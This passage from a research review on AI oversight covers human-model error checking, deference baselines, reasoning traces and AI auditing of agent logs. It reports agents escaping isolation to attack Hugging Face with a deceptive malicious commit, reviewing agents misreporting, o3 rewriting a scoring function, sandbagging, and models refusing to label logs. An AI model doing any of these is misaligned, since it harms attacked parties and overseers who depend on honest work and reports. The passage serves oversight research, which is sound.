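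In one case, a chatbot told a user that they were statistically less likely to have an eating disorder, which assumed that the user was male. It then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three raters who worked alone called the second message deceptive. Sonnet's list of possible answers included "deceptive" but ranked "truthful" first, and two of the three raters who saw the list chose "truthful". This was typical of deception questions where Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right. On those questions, only 11% of the raters who chose from the list picked the right answer.

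The comparison does not prove that the help caused the lost corrections. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. The models also had web search when they answered two of the question sets on their own, but not when they assisted raters. On one of those sets, which had 300 factual questions, accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's candidates. Without that set, Sonnet's help would have raised overall accuracy by about one point. But Sonnet got only about a fifth of those questions wrong, so the set cannot account for most of the lost corrections.

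Unaided people can still complement a model, because their errors overlapped less with Sonnet's than Gemini's did (a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60). Someone who always knew whether to trust Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78.0% of questions, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But across 260 automatic set-ups for making that choice, mostly based on confidence, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

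### Why deference is the baseline to beat

A person who accepts every answer from a model is exactly as accurate as the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people could do better. They recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, the same fields as the CELS part of FindTheFlaws. For each question, the participants followed these steps:

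1. They gave a probability for each answer.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and its argument, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

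GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the research questions and 73% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, neither group did better than they would have by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answers during their research, even when those answers were wrong. One wrote of finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". That is good evidence only if the research would probably have exposed an error. Suppose it exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. Finding nothing should then raise confidence from 75% to only 79%:

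0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.79

Because the research would also refute a fifth of the wrong answers, average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 63%, but in the experiment it rose. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what we already believe. Participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and corrected for that as they read, but this would not explain why their research failed to expose GPT-4's errors.

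The research questions that GPT-4 suggested were not much help, probably because a model that doesn't detect its own mistake can't easily direct someone to it. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those it had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed similar questions with a model, and half of them first read arguments for both answers. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people without the arguments 69%, and people with them 73%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that the two-sided arguments raised accuracy on questions the model got wrong. This modestly supports debate, though people who read the arguments still did not outscore the model alone.

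An influential 2022 study had more encouraging results. People who talked to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on general-knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6). Those who sent none did best. Hard questions may lead to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering when you know and deferring to the model when you don't. If a person knows a fifth of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the rest, the pair scores 80%. The pair beats the model without the person checking any of its arguments, but only if the person knows some answers that the model doesn't.

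Some experiments have the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes deferring to it look worse than it would be in practice. Deference then scores 50%, which almost any method can beat. People who always defer to a model that is right 99% of the time score 99% but catch none of its errors. An oversight method therefore needs to beat deference on accuracy, and its evaluation needs to report how many of the model's errors people catch.

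These null results come from tests of simple methods with a 2023 model and mostly non-expert judges. Recchia and colleagues say the results reveal little about how promising more elaborate methods are.

### Reasoning that a person can check

A checker that reasons at length could give the person more to verify, or only make its verdict more convincing. Its reasoning text is often hard to use. People who tried to diagnose such texts for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them long and repetitive, and several could not trace premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself or changed direction. These features are part of what makes extended reasoning effective, so the text that helps the model find an error may explain that error poorly.

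Asking people which format they prefer does not reliably identify the one that best helps them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, people preferred more structured presentations but detected and located errors better with simpler chains of thought. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but could also make wrong ones persuasive. Park and colleagues found that human readers' trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether the reasoning was sound.

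The clearest success comes from courts, where a reviewer has to confirm that the paperwork supports a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used debt cases to test an assistant that cites its sources. Reviewers who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and they took 24–34% less time on each requirement. Their precision rose with no sign of a fall in recall.

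A citation probably helps because reading the cited passage takes much less work than finding it. Shi and colleagues point to a similar result from an earlier fact-checking study, in which people relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

If a checker reviewing the van solution writes that the van takes 2 hours out and 3 hours back, so the trip cannot take 4.8 hours, a reader can confirm the error in seconds. If it writes that step 3 correctly applies the definition of average speed, it reassures the reader without helping them test the step. A checker often gives readers something to test when it finds an error, but it tends to just approve the step when it misses one. People may therefore get the least help with the errors that the checker misses.

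The person also needs the skill to do the test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised coding agents whose work sometimes contained a non-obvious defect. They resolved 28% of these silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. People who rated themselves more proficient in Python did better, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### Logs too long for people to read

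Sometimes the choice is between an unreliable AI reviewer and no review. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Three outside researchers who worked at OpenAI for six days give this account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models.

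The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of the errors. Checking was hard because the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which often failed to highlight the most important findings.

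The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they reviewed. One attacker had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The agent that summarised this episode did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewing agent suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

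GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They believe a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say that they could not have done the investigation without AI in the time they had.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well models detect misbehaviour in agent logs. They used a collection from METR (2025) in which human reviewers had labelled the misbehaviour. Some logs contained reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring. In one, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to solve a programming problem but rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. Others contained sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. The newer auditors included GPT-6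 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The second figure may not hold for unprompted sandbagging, because METR typically produced the examples by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing traces of the instruction from its reasoning.

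If misbehaviour is rare, most flags will be false alarms, as with reports that contain few errors. Suppose a company has 100,000 logs, 100 of which contain sandbagging. An auditor with these rates would catch 80 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 850 hours to review them all.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate has to correct for both kinds of error:

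share of logs with misbehaviour = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / informedness

If an auditor with an 80% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate flags 6.5% of logs, the estimated share of logs with misbehaviour is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. If its false alarm rate on those logs is actually 6%, the share is only about 0.7%. When misbehaviour is rare, a small error in the measured false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong, so people still need to read a random sample of logs themselves.

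### Filter, adviser or training signal

The most damaging error depends on how people use the checker.

| Use | What people examine | Error that matters most | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Only what the checker flags | A missed error | Errors caught within the number of flags people can review |
| Adviser | Every claim, alongside a verdict | Approval of an error the person would have caught alone | People's catch rate on the checker's misses, with and without its help |
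| Training signal | At most a sample | An error the checker accepts every time | Catch rate on work by a model trained against the checker |

When a checker is used as a filter, nobody reviews the claims it accepts, so any errors it misses stay in. This favours a checker that flags more claims, as long as reviewers have time to follow up the flags. In the earlier invented report, the direct checker raised about 32 flags, 12 of them correct, and the reasoning checker raised 165, 18 of them correct. A reviewer who can follow up every flag is better off with the reasoning checker. A reviewer with time for only 40 flags would find all 12 errors flagged by the direct checker, but only about four of those flagged by the reasoning checker if they picked flags at random.

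Ranking the flags would help if the checker puts real errors near the top. Chegini and colleagues found on safety data that reasoning can worsen the top of the ranking. But a ranking can still be useful when the checker's verdict is poor. In an auditing experiment by Anthropic, an automated agent working alone identified only one of three saboteur models. A person found the evidence needed to catch the other two by reading some of the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behaviour.

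When a checker advises a person, a false alarm often does less harm than a mistaken approval, because the person can test a specific accusation and dismiss it, while an approval gives them a reason to stop looking. The lost corrections in the study by Shi and colleagues are errors of this kind, as are the cases in the debate experiments where AI judges followed a critic that was wrong. A checker's own catch rate does not measure this harm, so someone has to test the checker and the person together. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's advice, which would at least record what they catch without it.

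When a checker's verdicts train another model, mistakes that follow a pattern matter more than random ones, which partly cancel out over many examples. DeepSeek's method, for example, compares 16 attempts at the same question. If all 16 are wrong but the checker accepts one, that attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1.7 for each right attempt when four of 16 succeed. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare trick that gets past the checker. If the checker instead accepts 15 sound solutions and rejects one that takes a valid but unfamiliar route, that solution has an advantage of −3.9, and the model learns to avoid the route. This makes the model less inventive, which is usually less dangerous than teaching it to produce convincing falsehoods.

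Adding people to the training process won't fix this if they rely on the same checker. Shi and colleagues warn that when assisted people repeat a model's errors, their feedback may still reward wrong or unsafe behaviour. A checker that reasons at length would probably catch many simpler errors, such as false calculations. The trained model would then be rewarded for errors that the checker still fails to catch, such as missing premises, which people also seldom notice.
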